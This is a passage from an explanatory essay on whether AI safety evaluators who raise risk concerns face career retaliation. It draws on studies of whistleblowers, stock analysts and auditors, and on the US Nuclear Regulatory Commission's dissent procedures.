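The reporting inequality assumes that Nadia cares about results. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares three possible motives for whistleblowers: to clear their conscience, to benefit society, or to punish the employer. It finds that the best policy depends on which motive whistleblowers have.

An evaluator who wants a clear conscience will report if that is worth more than $600,000 to her, even if she thinks nobody will act. Giving the regulator stronger powers would hardly affect her choice, but protecting her equity would make her more likely to report. An evaluator who wants to hurt the company may report small faults to trigger a heavy fine. Heyes and Kapur conclude that neither the largest possible penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint is generally best, even when pursuing complaints costs nothing.

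Beri and Baker found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, but "moral" covers both the wish to clear one's conscience and the wish to prevent harm, which call for different policies.

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2015) asks how large a reward should be when reporting a violation harms the employee who reports it and employees can also invent violations. As the harm to the reporter grows, the reward has to rise too, or nobody will report. But when the harm is very large, Givati finds that the best reward is zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to have someone suffer that much by reporting it. That conclusion presumably weakens when the violation could kill many people. The model also treats the harm to the reporter as fixed, though a law against retaliation could reduce it.

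The risk of false reports has a similar effect. If a false report has a good chance of succeeding, an employer may be punished even when it obeys the law, so it has less reason to obey. A larger reward for true reports can restore the deterrent, but when the risk is high enough, the reward needed would attract so many false reports that Givati again recommends offering no reward.

Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, write that false reports have not been a major problem for several American whistleblower programmes. They recommend larger rewards where retaliation is severe, along with tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, warns that some kinds of reward could discourage employers from hiring.

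Some false alarms may be worth accepting. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2024) describes an economic model in which a larger reward makes each report less informative and silence more informative. In the earlier example, suppose a reward persuades every evaluator who detects a danger to report it, but also produces reports on 10% of the safe models. The board now gets 260 reports, of which 180 (69%) are correct. Before the reward, it got 54, all correct. But the chance that an unreported model is unsafe falls from 15.4% to 2.7%. A board that can check 260 reports should prefer this outcome.

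### When nobody can verify the risk

Most of these models assume there is a fact to report. In Givati's model, the employer either broke the law or didn't, so a report is either true or false. Nadia and her chief executive disagree about an estimate rather than a fact of this kind. A sanction for false reports could punish her if her honest estimate turned out too high. A reward that depends on a fine might pay her nothing, because there may be no violation to fine.

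The silence calculation also becomes harder if people disagree about how much risk makes a model "unsafe". It was based on the assumptions that a model is either safe or unsafe and that evaluators never raise false alarms. Without an agreed threshold, the board can't estimate what share of dangers its evaluators detect, let alone what share of those they report.

The reporting inequality also needs a term for the probability that the harm would occur. If the harm were certain, Nadia would report when she valued preventing it at more than $6 million. If there is only a 10% chance of an attack, the threshold rises to $60 million, and if she comes to accept her employer's estimate of 1%, it rises to $600 million. She can therefore justify staying silent by lowering her estimate, without deciding to hide anything. A fuller calculation would also include the cost of delaying a product that turned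 out to be safe.

Levitt and Snyder's solution depends on outcomes too. In their model, an employer can reward honest warnings cheaply when the project goes ahead, because the result eventually reveals something about the work behind it. In Nadia's case, a year without an incident would give little evidence about whether her estimate or her employer's was right. This problem affects Chassang and Padró i Miquel's random inspections somewhat less, since they protect a reporter by concealing who reported, whether or not she is right, but an inspector at Nadia's company would still have to decide whose estimate to believe.

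Prendergast's theory fits this situation well, and it applies even without a violation or a threat. The longer a company has to wait for evidence about who was right, the more it has to judge evaluators by whether their conclusions seem sensible to their managers. The company could reduce the pressure to agree with managers by letting an evaluator record her estimate before she hears her manager's opinion, and by asking reviewers who haven't heard that opinion to grade her methods.

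## What happened to the careers of known whistleblowers

To use the reporting inequality, an evaluator like Nadia needs realistic estimates of the chance of retaliation and the loss it would cause. Several research teams have traced what happened to people who reported wrongdoing, mostly fraud rather than technical dangers. The share who lost their jobs ranges from about a fifth in one study to well over half in others. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers found their subjects.

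### People who sued over fraud

The False Claims Act is an American law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), by far the largest study of whistleblowers' careers, began with a list of 5,138 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. More than half of them were about federal health programmes.

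The paper gives the number of whistleblowers as both "approximately 1,600" and 1,168. The first figure refers to the 1,635 employees whom court documents identified as having sued. The second excludes the 467 whom the authors could not trace in public records. Some of the most important results come from as few as 86 people.

The court files cover 897 employees who complained internally before they sued. By the employees' own account, employers ignored the complaint in 61% of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10% and opened an internal investigation in 6%. The remaining files don't record the employer's response.

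Dey and colleagues report that dismissals made up 37% of cases and that about 20% involved no retaliation. These are percentages of 1,355 coded entries, not of employees, because one employee could report several penalties. Of the 897 employees, 505 (56%) were dismissed and 275 (31%) reported no retaliation, assuming no one was recorded twice under the same heading. Both outcomes were therefore much more common among employees than the published percentages suggest.

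To see what happened next, the authors looked for whistleblowers from publicly traded companies on a professional networking site and found 89.

| | Next job | Latest job, about eight years after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the old job | 31% | 43% |
| Equivalent | 21% | 15% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| Not enough information | 16% | 15% |

The average gap before the next job was 1.1 years. These fairly encouraging results come from 89 people, about 5% of the employees in the court files. They are probably among the more successful, because people who are out of work or have left their profession have less reason to keep a public profile up to date.

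### Income, debt and family life

Dey and colleagues matched 86 of these 89 people with coworkers of similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company and had not sued. They didn't know what anyone earned, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Compared with their coworkers, the whistleblowers ended up in neighbourhoods with median incomes 7.3% lower in the first year after the lawsuit and 8.6% lower over ten years, or about $6,500 a year.

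Neighbourhood income is a crude measure of lost pay. An engineer who loses half her salary but keeps her house shows almost no loss. The 8.6% figure appears in the abstract alongside the 1,168 whistleblowers, but it comes from the 86 pairs. Among all 1,168, neighbourhood income was practically the same a year after the lawsuit as a year before, at just under $75,600. Without a comparison group, that doesn't show whether they would otherwise have moved somewhere richer.

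Over ten years, neighbourhood income fell by 9.5% for ordinary employees and 7.8% for middle managers. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos of their research, says that middle managers did not appear to bear substantial costs, which doesn't fit the figures in the full paper. For senior managers, neighbourhood income if anything rose, but this measure can miss damage to a career. Of the six senior managers whose careers the researchers could follow, none is known to have gone straight to a job as good as the old one. Two took worse jobs and three became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, one had a better job than the old one and three had worse jobs.

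Whistleblowers were also more likely than their colleagues to face court judgments and liens, which are often a sign of unpaid debt. The difference was 7.7 percentage points in the first year and about two points a year over longer periods. The records showed no increase in bankruptcies, divorces, traffic violations or criminal records. The divorce result is weak because the records probably miss most divorces. They show a divorce filing for only 0.5% of the 1,168 whistleblowers in the ten years after their lawsuits, which is implausibly low for American adults.

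The paper compares these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000. This is the share of lawsuits that settle (18.5%) multiplied by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical whistleblower's share of 20%. But that average already seems to include the courts and years in which nothing settled, so the calculation probably adjusts for unsuccessful lawsuits twice. The paper also gives total settlements of $18.3 billion from the 5,138 lawsuits, which implies an average reward closer to $700,000 per lawsuit.

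Either average is a poor guide to what one employee should expect, because a few very large settlements account for much of the money. Nearly three quarters of the employees' cases produced no settlement and so usually no reward. Those who received money waited an average of four years after filing, so it did little to cover living expenses in the year after a dismissal.

### What larger rewards did to reporting

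Dey and colleagues used the same lawsuits to test whether larger rewards lead to more reports. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to win. For example, the 2002 ruling allowed damages to exceed the amount claimed in the original complaint. Dey's team compared the change in those regions with the change elsewhere over the same years.

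Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more lawsuits, though the increase was only weakly significant. The government spent about 36.5% longer investigating the average lawsuit. The share of lawsuits it joined rose by 3.2 percentage points, and the share that settled rose by 3 points. If larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the government would presumably have dropped more of them quickly.

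The 1994 ruling complicates this interpretation because it limited the government's power to block a settlement in a lawsuit it had not joined. That could have led to more settlements even if the evidence had not improved. It also gave the government a new reason to join lawsuits, which was to keep control of them. The ruling is harder to use as an explanation for the longer investigations.

Critics of rewards also worry that employees will go straight to the authorities instead of giving their employer a chance to fix the problem. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found no sign of this. The share of lawsuits that followed an internal report rose by about one percentage point, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 1.5 points. Still, 46% of the employees had not reported internally. An earlier version of the paper (2019) treated the low settlement rate as a reason to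 worry about baseless claims. The 2021 version is more favourable to rewards because it compares outcomes before and after rewards increased.

### Famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their 30 well-known cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case. Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of cases, helped it in 17–30% and made little or no difference in 23–40%.

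The ranges again reflect unclear records. Thirteen of the 30 people (43%) clearly suffered, and four more may have, for a total of up to 17 (57%). The 57–67% range for retaliation similarly represents 17 certain cases and three unclear ones. The ranges account only for missing information, not for the chance involved in drawing a small sample. A conventional 95% confidence interval around 17 cases out of 30 runs from about 39% to 73%.

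Career harm seems to have been somewhat less common than retaliation, so some people who faced retaliation probably recovered. The career benefits are less relevant to evaluators than they look. The paper's example is Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a clean water activist. She never worked for the company, so she didn't risk losing a job there.

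### The cost of losing a job this way

For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, whom they found through advocacy groups and personal contacts. They included only people who had left their position as a result of their report, so their figures describe the consequences of this kind of job loss but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

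Sixty people gave their earnings before and after whistleblowing. Forty now earned less, nine the same and eleven more. The report also gives an average fall in earnings of 67%, which cannot be right for the whole group. Even if the forty had lost all their income, the average fall would be at most 67%, and the eleven who earned more would bring it down. The figure may apply only to the forty, or the authors may have confused it with the share of people whose earnings fell, which is also 67%.

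Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average, about three times the gap that Dey and colleagues found. One would expect this difference from the two methods, because someone with an up-to-date professional profile probably has a job, while someone in touch with a whistleblower support group may well have sought help because things went badly.

These people also had new expenses. Of the 40 who gave their legal costs, 10 had spent more than £100,000, though 17 had spent £10,000 or less. Twenty-nine people tried to retrain, at an average cost of about £16,000. Lost income and new expenses since the report averaged a combined £216,987 per person.

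Whistleblowing also takes time. Of the 61 people who estimated how long they had spent on their case, 24 put it at more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. They had to learn legal terms, gather evidence, and brief lawyers, journalists and politicians. *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* (2023), a journal article that also draws on a survey of whistleblowers, treats this work as labour that people often have to do on a reduced income, and argues that it uses up time they need to rebuild a livelihood.

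About two thirds of the 92 said their mental health had worsened, and a similar share said the same of their physical health. They all attributed changes in their health to their report. People who were coping well may have been less likely to answer a survey about the harms of whistleblowing, though the authors think the survey could instead understate those harms, because their respondents had more support than most whistleblowers.

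### Being hired again

Many whistleblowers believe that employers refuse to hire them because of what they reported. Kenny and colleagues asked about this directly, and 77 people answered. Twenty-two said they had not been blacklisted in their industry, which leaves 55, or 71%, who said they had. About 64% of those who answered said they had seen written proof, and 21% had proof by word of mouth. (The published percentages add up to 113%, presumably because some people had both.)

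The share with written proof is surprisingly high, since rejected applicants rarely see what an employer wrote about them. The survey doesn't establish what the documents contained. A list of banned workers would show that companies were coordinating, but a bad reference would not.

Hennequin (2023), in *Whistleblowing as a Career Crisis*, studied the careers of 11 French whistleblowers who had lost their jobs in retaliation. She describes a slow recovery in which people came to a standstill, then reassessed their careers before looking for work. They had the psychological difficulties common after any job loss, along with particular problems of isolation, reputation and trust. Eleven accounts can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that part of the delay in returning to work comes before people start applying for jobs.

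The employment records are consistent with discrimination but don't prove it. In the study by Dey and colleagues, 35% of whistleblowers changed industry for their next job and 21% became self-employed. Employers in their field may have turned them away, but people also change industry because they are tired of the old one or get a better offer.

The whistleblowers' comparison group was colleagues who had not sued, most of whom had presumably not just lost their jobs. The 8.6% difference therefore combines any penalty for being a known whistleblower with the ordinary effect of being out of work. Comparing whistleblowers with people the same companies had laid off for other reasons would help to separate the two. A more direct test would be to send employers pairs of similar applications, only one of which mentioned a past whistleblowing report.

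Discrimination by some employers would matter less to a whistleblower if others were keen to hire them, as the Center for AI Safety was with Devin Kim. This is difficult for most applicants because they need an employer who both knows about their report and approves of it.

### How selection distorts the figures

According to Dey and colleagues, *Who blows the whistle on corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covered 216 corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004 and included 17 employee whistleblowers. Fourteen of the 17 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

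| Study | People counted | Share who lost their job |
|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who complained internally, then sued | 56% dismissed |
| Beri and Baker | 30 famous whistleblowers | 20–30% unjustly dismissed |
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | 17 employees in cases of corporate fraud | 82%, including forced resignations and changed duties |
| Kenny and colleagues | 92 people who had left their position | 63% dismissed |

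None of these studies began with a complete list of everyone who raised a concern. An invented example shows how much this can distort their results. Suppose 1,000 employees dissent and their employers penalise 100 of them, a true rate of 10%. Suppose also that 60% of the penalised cases become public but only 5% of the other 900 do, because retaliation is newsworthy and people who have already lost their jobs have less reason to keep quiet. The public then knows of 60 people who were penalised and 45 who weren't. A researcher who studies all 105 known cases will find that 57% were penalised, nearly six times the true rate, even if every case is recorded accurately.

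More generally, if the true rate is *p* and a penalised case is *k* times as likely to become known as any other, the rate among known cases is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

In the example, penalised cases are 12 times as likely as others to become known (*k* = 12). If they were only three times as likely, the same 57% would imply a true rate of 31%. If they were half as likely, because companies paid people they had punished to stay silent, the true rate would be 73%. Beri and Baker's figure for retaliation also starts at 57%, so it is compatible with almost any true rate without some knowledge of *k*.

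Whistleblowers didn't have to be famous to be included in the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues used, which is a major advantage, but they are still a selected group. If an employer fixes the problem and thanks the employee, there is nothing to sue over. Dey and colleagues cite research on drug industry whistleblowers by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), who found that few had set out to sue and that the company's response eventually led them to. If so, bad treatment is part of why these people are in the sample. The list also leaves out about 2,500 lawsuits that were still secret, some of them probably because the whistleblower still worked for the company and had persuaded a judge to keep the case sealed.

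Combining more studies of the same kind would not remove the bias. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that 31 considered only the whistleblower's perspective. Most observed people at a single point in time, and 26 included Americans, although the consequences may differ by country. One of the Norwegian studies, for instance, suggests that consequences are milder in Norway because the differences in power between managers and staff are smaller.

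### Fraud reports and risk estimates

The findings about life after dismissal apply to safety evaluators better than the dismissal rates do. A dismissed evaluator, like someone dismissed for reporting fraud, has to pay lawyers, explain a gap in her career and find time to look for work. But suing an employer for fraud is rare and drastic, whereas evaluators routinely produce findings as part of their job. The chance of dismissal for each adverse finding must be lower than 56%, because companies would otherwise soon have no evaluators.

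An evaluator is also less likely to be proved right. When a company pays millions to settle a fraud case, the whistleblower has something to show the next employer, even if the company admits nothing. Nadia has only her estimate, and her contract forbids her to disclose the test scores behind it. But a new employer may find a disagreement about risk less threatening than an accusation of crime. None of these studies shows which effect is stronger.

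Even the cases closest to safety research tend to involve a fact that someone could check. Dey and colleagues describe a whistleblower at the University of South Florida whose lawsuit alleged that research data had been falsified. He reported this to his superiors and the university began an inquiry, but according to the court file he lost his job. An investigator could check his claim by comparing the published data with the laboratory notebooks, but could not check a forecast that way. Safety violations made up 20% of Beri and Baker's cases, but these involved only six people, too few to calculate a separate rate.

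Nadia is also less likely to receive a reward that makes up for lost income, since her employer may not have broken any law. A hospital billing clerk who exposes fraud can do similar work for thousands of other employers, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If Nadia leaves the industry, as 42% of the whistleblowers in the career profiles eventually left theirs, she may have to give up her specialty.

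The time she takes to find an equivalent job could matter more than the shares she forfeits on the day she leaves. Her grant was worth $400,000 a year, so she would lose about $440,000 in shares over the 1.1-year gap that Dey and colleagues found, if her new employer matched the grant. Over the three and a half years that Kenny and colleagues reported, she would lose $1.4 million, assuming her old employer would have kept paying her at the same rate. She would also lose her salary during the gap.

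## Promotion and pay among analysts, auditors and outspoken employees

Most evaluators never sue their employer. If an adverse finding harms Nadia's career, the harm may well be a missed promotion, which wouldn't appear in any court file. Stock analysts and auditors are in a similar position, since the people who pay for their assessments often hope for a particular answer. Their assessments are also recorded, so researchers can compare thousands of them without waiting for anyone to complain.

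### Accuracy and optimism among stock analysts

Stock analysts at brokerage houses forecast how much companies will earn. Many large houses also underwrite shares, earning fees for bringing a company's shares to market. Investors want accurate forecasts, while the bankers and the companies prefer high ones. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied which kind helped an analyst's career, using forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000.

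They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between brokerage houses. Each year they used a magazine's poll of money managers to class ten houses as high-status, and these employed about 23% of analysts. They counted a move into this group as a promotion and a move out as a demotion. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, about 2.7% of those at other houses moved up in a given year, and about 7.8% of those at high-status houses moved down.

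To measure accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts covering each company by how far their forecasts missed its actual earnings. Ranking within each company kept analysts from scoring higher just because they covered predictable companies. The best analyst scored 100 and the worst 0, and each analyst's overall score was an average across companies and over three years. The optimism score was the share of an analyst's forecasts that exceeded the average of the other analysts' forecasts for the same company. Hong and Kubik then compared optimists with analysts of similar accuracy and experience, allowing for differences between employers.

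| Analysts compared with their peers | Yearly chance of moving up (usually 2.7%) | Yearly chance of moving down (usually 7.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 1.4 points lower | 4.8 points higher |
| Most accurate tenth | 1.1 points higher | 2.5 points lower, but could be chance |
| Most optimistic tenth | 2.5 points higher | 3.2 points lower |
| Most pessimistic tenth | No clear difference | No clear difference |

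Brokerage houses rewarded accuracy. The most accurate analysts were about 41% more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate were about 62% more likely to move down. But the most optimistic analysts were about 90% more likely to move up, even though optimists tended to be slightly less accurate. The 90% estimate is uncertain, because the sample contains only about 170 promotions and the result is barely statistically significant. Optimism seems to have helped analysts move up, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it helped more than accuracy did.

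The most pessimistic analysts did about as well as everyone else. If AI companies behave the same way, nobody has to punish Nadia for her finding. Colleagues who find less danger get promoted faster, and she has no dismissal or bad review to show a court.

### When the employer had money at stake

Hong and Kubik also looked at analysts who covered shares that their own house had recently underwritten. Only the top houses did much underwriting, so this comparison concerns demotions. For an analyst with no such shares, being among the most optimistic lowered the yearly chance of demotion by 1.7 percentage points. If these shares made up 5% of the analyst's portfolio, optimism lowered it by about three points more. The extra risk of demotion from poor accuracy also fell, from about six points to about four.

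These results most resemble Nadia's situation, because her employer also profits directly from a favourable assessment. They are also among the weaker results, significant only at the 10% level.

Accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth of analysts raised the risk of demotion by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by only 4.6 from 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik cite press accounts of Jonathan Cohen, a Merrill Lynch analyst who would not accept the projections of technology companies' managers. He left, and Merrill Lynch hired Henry Blodget, who accepted them. After the shares he had championed collapsed, the firm gave him the coveted job of covering Microsoft.

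### Other reasons analysts shade their forecasts

Bankers' approval may not be the only reason optimistic analysts get ahead. Ke and Yu (2006) argue that analysts bias their forecasts to please a company's managers, who then give them better access to private information. Ke and Yu found the same pattern at brokerages with no investment banking business. Evaluators who test another company's model also depend on its managers for access, so separating them from the people who sell the product might not be enough to keep them independent.

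Analysts may also want to please a future employer. *Career concerns of banking analysts* examines people who forecast the earnings of banks that might hire them. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank tended to be relatively high and their last relatively low, which would make the last forecast easier for the bank to beat. They didn't do this for banks unlikely to hire them, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. The pattern grew stronger after the Global Settlement, a set of agreements in which American regulators required large banks to separate research from investment banking. An evaluator at an outside testing organisation may likewise hope to work for one of the AI companies whose models she tests.

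Optimism isn't always the best strategy, though. *Analyst forecast consistency* found that analysts whose errors were consistent were less likely to be demoted, and that some deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more consistent. An investor who knows that an analyst's forecasts are always five cents too low can add five cents. The benefit was greater where more of the investors were institutions, presumably because institutions check analysts' past errors. An evaluator known to be cautious could be useful in the same way, but only to a board that had seen enough of her estimates to know how cautious she was.

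### Audit offices that reported weaknesses

Since 2004, American rules have required auditors of larger listed companies to report publicly any serious weakness in a client's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of its accounts. The client chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers changed this arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, followed the local offices of audit firms from 2004 to 2016, a total of 4,996 office-years. For each client whose controls an office criticised, the office's client numbers grew 2.2 percentage points less over the next year and its fees grew 6.1 points less. An average office had about 13 clients, so it would have to criticise three or four of them to have one fewer client than it otherwise would. The effect on fees was more serious, because fees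 grew by an average of 5.4% a year and a single critical report was enough to cancel that growth.

Clients who receive a critical report often change auditors, which could by itself explain the lost growth. Cowle and Rowe therefore excluded clients that left an office after it criticised them. The lost growth they measured came from other companies, mostly prospective clients that chose a different auditor. The effect was larger when the criticised client was one of the office's bigger ones or had a more severe weakness.

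Perhaps these offices were simply worse at auditing, or had worse clients. Cowle and Rowe tested this in several ways:

- They allowed for the number of misstatements in clients' accounts, public corrections of those accounts, and lawsuits against the audit firm.
- They compared each office with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in quality between offices.
- They followed growth for three years. In the second year the losses shrank to 0.8 points for clients and 2.9 for fees, and by the third they had disappeared. A bad office would presumably have kept losing business.
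- They looked at who remained. The share of an office's clients that showed warning signs of misstated accounts fell after critical reports, so it was apparently the riskier companies that stayed away. Incompetent auditors would be more likely to drive away the careful ones.

Given these checks, a lasting difference in quality is an unlikely explanation. The checks are less effective against temporary problems, such as a local downturn that causes companies to neglect their controls and also leaves auditors with less work. Cowle and Rowe also found that when companies with clean reports left a critical office, they tended to move to a more lenient one. Some of this would happen by chance, because the comparison included only companies whose old office had criticised someone, and offices criticised nobody in about three quarters of office-years. The published version, *Don't Make Me Look Bad*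 (Cowle and Rowe, 2022), adds that offices recovered some of their lost growth when they issued fewer critical reports.

Concern for an office's growth gives managers a reason to discourage criticism, though growth doesn't measure what happens to individual careers. Cowle and Rowe describe a 2018 lawsuit by Mauro Botta, a former senior manager at the audit firm PwC. He alleges that the firm reprimanded him for pointing out weak controls and took him off a client's audit at the request of the client's finance chief. He also says a partner told him that reporting a weakness would have made the firm uncompetitive. If his account is correct, his own managers penalized him for criticism because they were worried about clients.

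Some clients also seem to punish auditors directly. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) summarises Eric Lohwasser's research on companies that narrowly missed analysts' forecasts. The interpretation of the firings is that the auditors had refused to allow questionable accounting, but the companies may just have wanted someone to blame.

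Auditors can also suffer for being too lenient. According to earlier research that Cowle and Rowe cite, companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor after having to correct their accounts, and the responsible office then loses market share. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds ‘Big 4’ Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* describes the press as another check on auditors. These pressures give auditors a selfish reason to report problems that would come to light anyway.

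### Employees who challenge a practice

Most people who object to something at work are not analysts or auditors, and their managers have no accuracy score to consult. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging remarks, which aim to change an accepted practice, from supportive ones, which defend it. Burris ran one field study and two experiments, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises in *Topic: Upward Communication*.

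In the field study of 281 restaurants, people who made more challenging remarks received worse performance ratings. This is hard to interpret on its own, since poor performers may have more to complain about. So in an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who was either challenging or supportive. They rated the challenger as less effective, less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. Burris found a similar pattern in 51 teams of four undergraduates who planned supplies for a small chain of bookshops. The students had no careers at stake, but the experiments make it less likely that challengers get low ratings only because they are worse at their jobs.

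In *What do proactive people do?* (2001), a two-year study of 180 employees, Seibert, Kraimer and Crant found that people who spoke up more had smaller pay rises and fewer promotions. However, the researchers measured speaking up at the end of the two years, after those rises and promotions, so some employees may have become outspoken because their employer had passed them over.

The same study found that innovation, an understanding of office politics and taking charge of one's own career were all associated with faster progress. In *Proactive personality and career success*, Seibert, Crant and Kraimer (1999) had found that the more proactive of 496 employees had higher pay and more promotions. Employers therefore don't seem to object to initiative in general. An evaluator's career may benefit from building a better test but suffer from using it to oppose a launch.

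Other research suggests that speaking up can help. Burris et al. (2022) describe one line of studies in which supervisors give better ratings to employees who speak up, and another in which they retaliate. The outcome may depend partly on whether the manager notices. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), Burris, Detert and Romney compared how much employees thought they spoke up with how much their managers thought they did, using data on 7,578 subordinates and 335 managers. Employees who overestimated how much they spoke up, compared with their managers' view, had worse outcomes, measured by performance ratings and dismissals. Those who underestimated it did better, as did those who agreed with their managers that they spoke up a lot.

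Nadia's finding challenges the launch plan but supports the company's own safety policy. Burris's results suggest that she might get a better reception if she emphasised the policy, for example by pointing out that the company had already chosen the threshold. This would be easy to try, and she wouldn't have to change any scores.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Every company an analyst covers eventually announces its earnings, so the analyst's forecasts can be checked. The average analyst covered about nine companies a year, and Hong and Kubik's three-year accuracy score typically drew on about 28 results. Competitors' forecasts could be checked against each of the same results. An analyst whose pessimistic forecasts were right could therefore prove it, and a more prestigious brokerage might hire her.

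An AI evaluator may never build such a record. Suppose Nadia assesses twelve models in three years and, as before, puts the chance that each one leads to a serious attack at 10%, while her employer puts it at 1%. Even if she is right about every model, there is a 28% chance that none of them leads to a serious attack. An observer who initially thought Nadia and her employer equally likely to be right should then give her estimates only a 24% chance of being right.

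For rarer disasters, an observer can learn almost nothing from the record. If Nadia estimates the risk at 1% and her employer estimates it at 0.1%, she still has a 47% chance of being right after twelve models without an attack. It would take about 330 such models to favour the employer's estimate by 20 to 1. This also assumes that the company ignores her finding, since any safeguards it added in response would hide whether she was right.

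Auditors are closer to a safety evaluator's position than analysts are. They must report a weakness if there is a "reasonable possibility" that it would let a serious error through, and a client that fixes the weakness may never have such an error. But auditors examine many companies every year, and enough of those companies later correct their accounts to expose some auditors who missed something. An AI model would have to cause a catastrophe before a lenient evaluator could be exposed in the same way.

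An evaluator without a record of accuracy depends more on whether her manager finds her conclusions sensible, as in Prendergast's theory of yes men. This is probably hardest on new evaluators. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000) that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate.

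An evaluator could build a partial record by also making predictions that someone can check within weeks, such as how much a model's score will rise with further testing, or whether outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within a month. A company could score these predictions much as Hong and Kubik scored earnings forecasts, by comparing evaluators who had predicted the same thing. A good score would show that an evaluator understood the models and was honest about her uncertainty, though she may still be wrong about how often a real attacker will try.

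## Surveys and inspections of safety staff

Evaluators need a fair hearing when their managers disagree with them, even if nobody can check their forecasts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has a formal dissent programme for this purpose. The NRC sells nothing, but its managers have schedules to meet and earlier decisions to defend. The agency has asked its staff several times whether using the programme hurts their careers, and its inspector general has compared some of their complaints with personnel records.

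Disputes at the NRC can also resemble Nadia's. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes one about the Palo Verde plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with a single generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and at least one of its employees filed a formal dissent. As with Nadia's estimate, a few weeks without an accident would not show who was right.

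### How an employee files a dissent

NRC staff can dissent at two stages. While a document is still a draft, someone involved in writing or reviewing it can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee who disagrees files a differing professional opinion. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the second procedure, whose deadlines the agency has since shortened:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor, which the agency expects to settle most issues.
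2. If it doesn't, the employee submits a form. Contractors can do so too, and can ask the agency to pay for the time it takes. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can have a willing manager act as a surrogate.
3. The Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme, helps assign the dissent to a senior manager, such as the head of an office or region.
4. That manager, the enforcement office and the employee set up a panel of people who know the subject. It has three members, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.
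5. The panel reports its conclusions and recommendations. The senior manager then makes a decision, explains it to the employee and sets dates for any follow-up.
6. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office involved reports directly to them. The manager who made the decision sends a statement of views on the disputed points.

The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months. In a 2008 case, an employee objected to how the agency planned to close Generic Safety Issue 191. NRC records show that the programme accepted the dissent on 6 October, the day it arrived, and a panel was in place by early November. According to the file the NRC (2010) released, the office director wrote his statement for the appeal on 9 July 2009, by which time the employee had been in open disagreement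 with management for nine months.

A special panel that reviewed the programme for the NRC (2002) recommended the appeal stage. It also wanted the agency to reduce fear of retaliation and to recognise people for filing dissents.

Nadia would benefit a good deal from such a procedure. People outside her team would read her full argument, and a named manager would have to answer it. The objection can also reach the top of the organisation. NRC staff told the commissioners in a paper on reactor inspections that they had considered a colleague's non-concurrence while drafting the paper, whereas the board committee at Nadia's company might receive two lines about her test.

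The panel only advises, however, and a senior manager makes the decision. Harrison (2018) interviewed managers and staff for an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, and found wide agreement that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. Giving staff a formal answer is a decent reason to have the procedures, but it wouldn't be enough for an evaluator who wants to stop a launch.

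Harrison also compared the NRC with other organisations. The drug centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used an ombudsman as the contact point for dissent, and its managers had to write a memo if they decided against a recommendation. The FDA's survey results had improved after it made differing opinions more visible. NASA let staff dissent anonymously. Harrison thought anonymity was impractical for a non-concurrence because it comes from someone working on the document.

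### What NRC employees expected to happen

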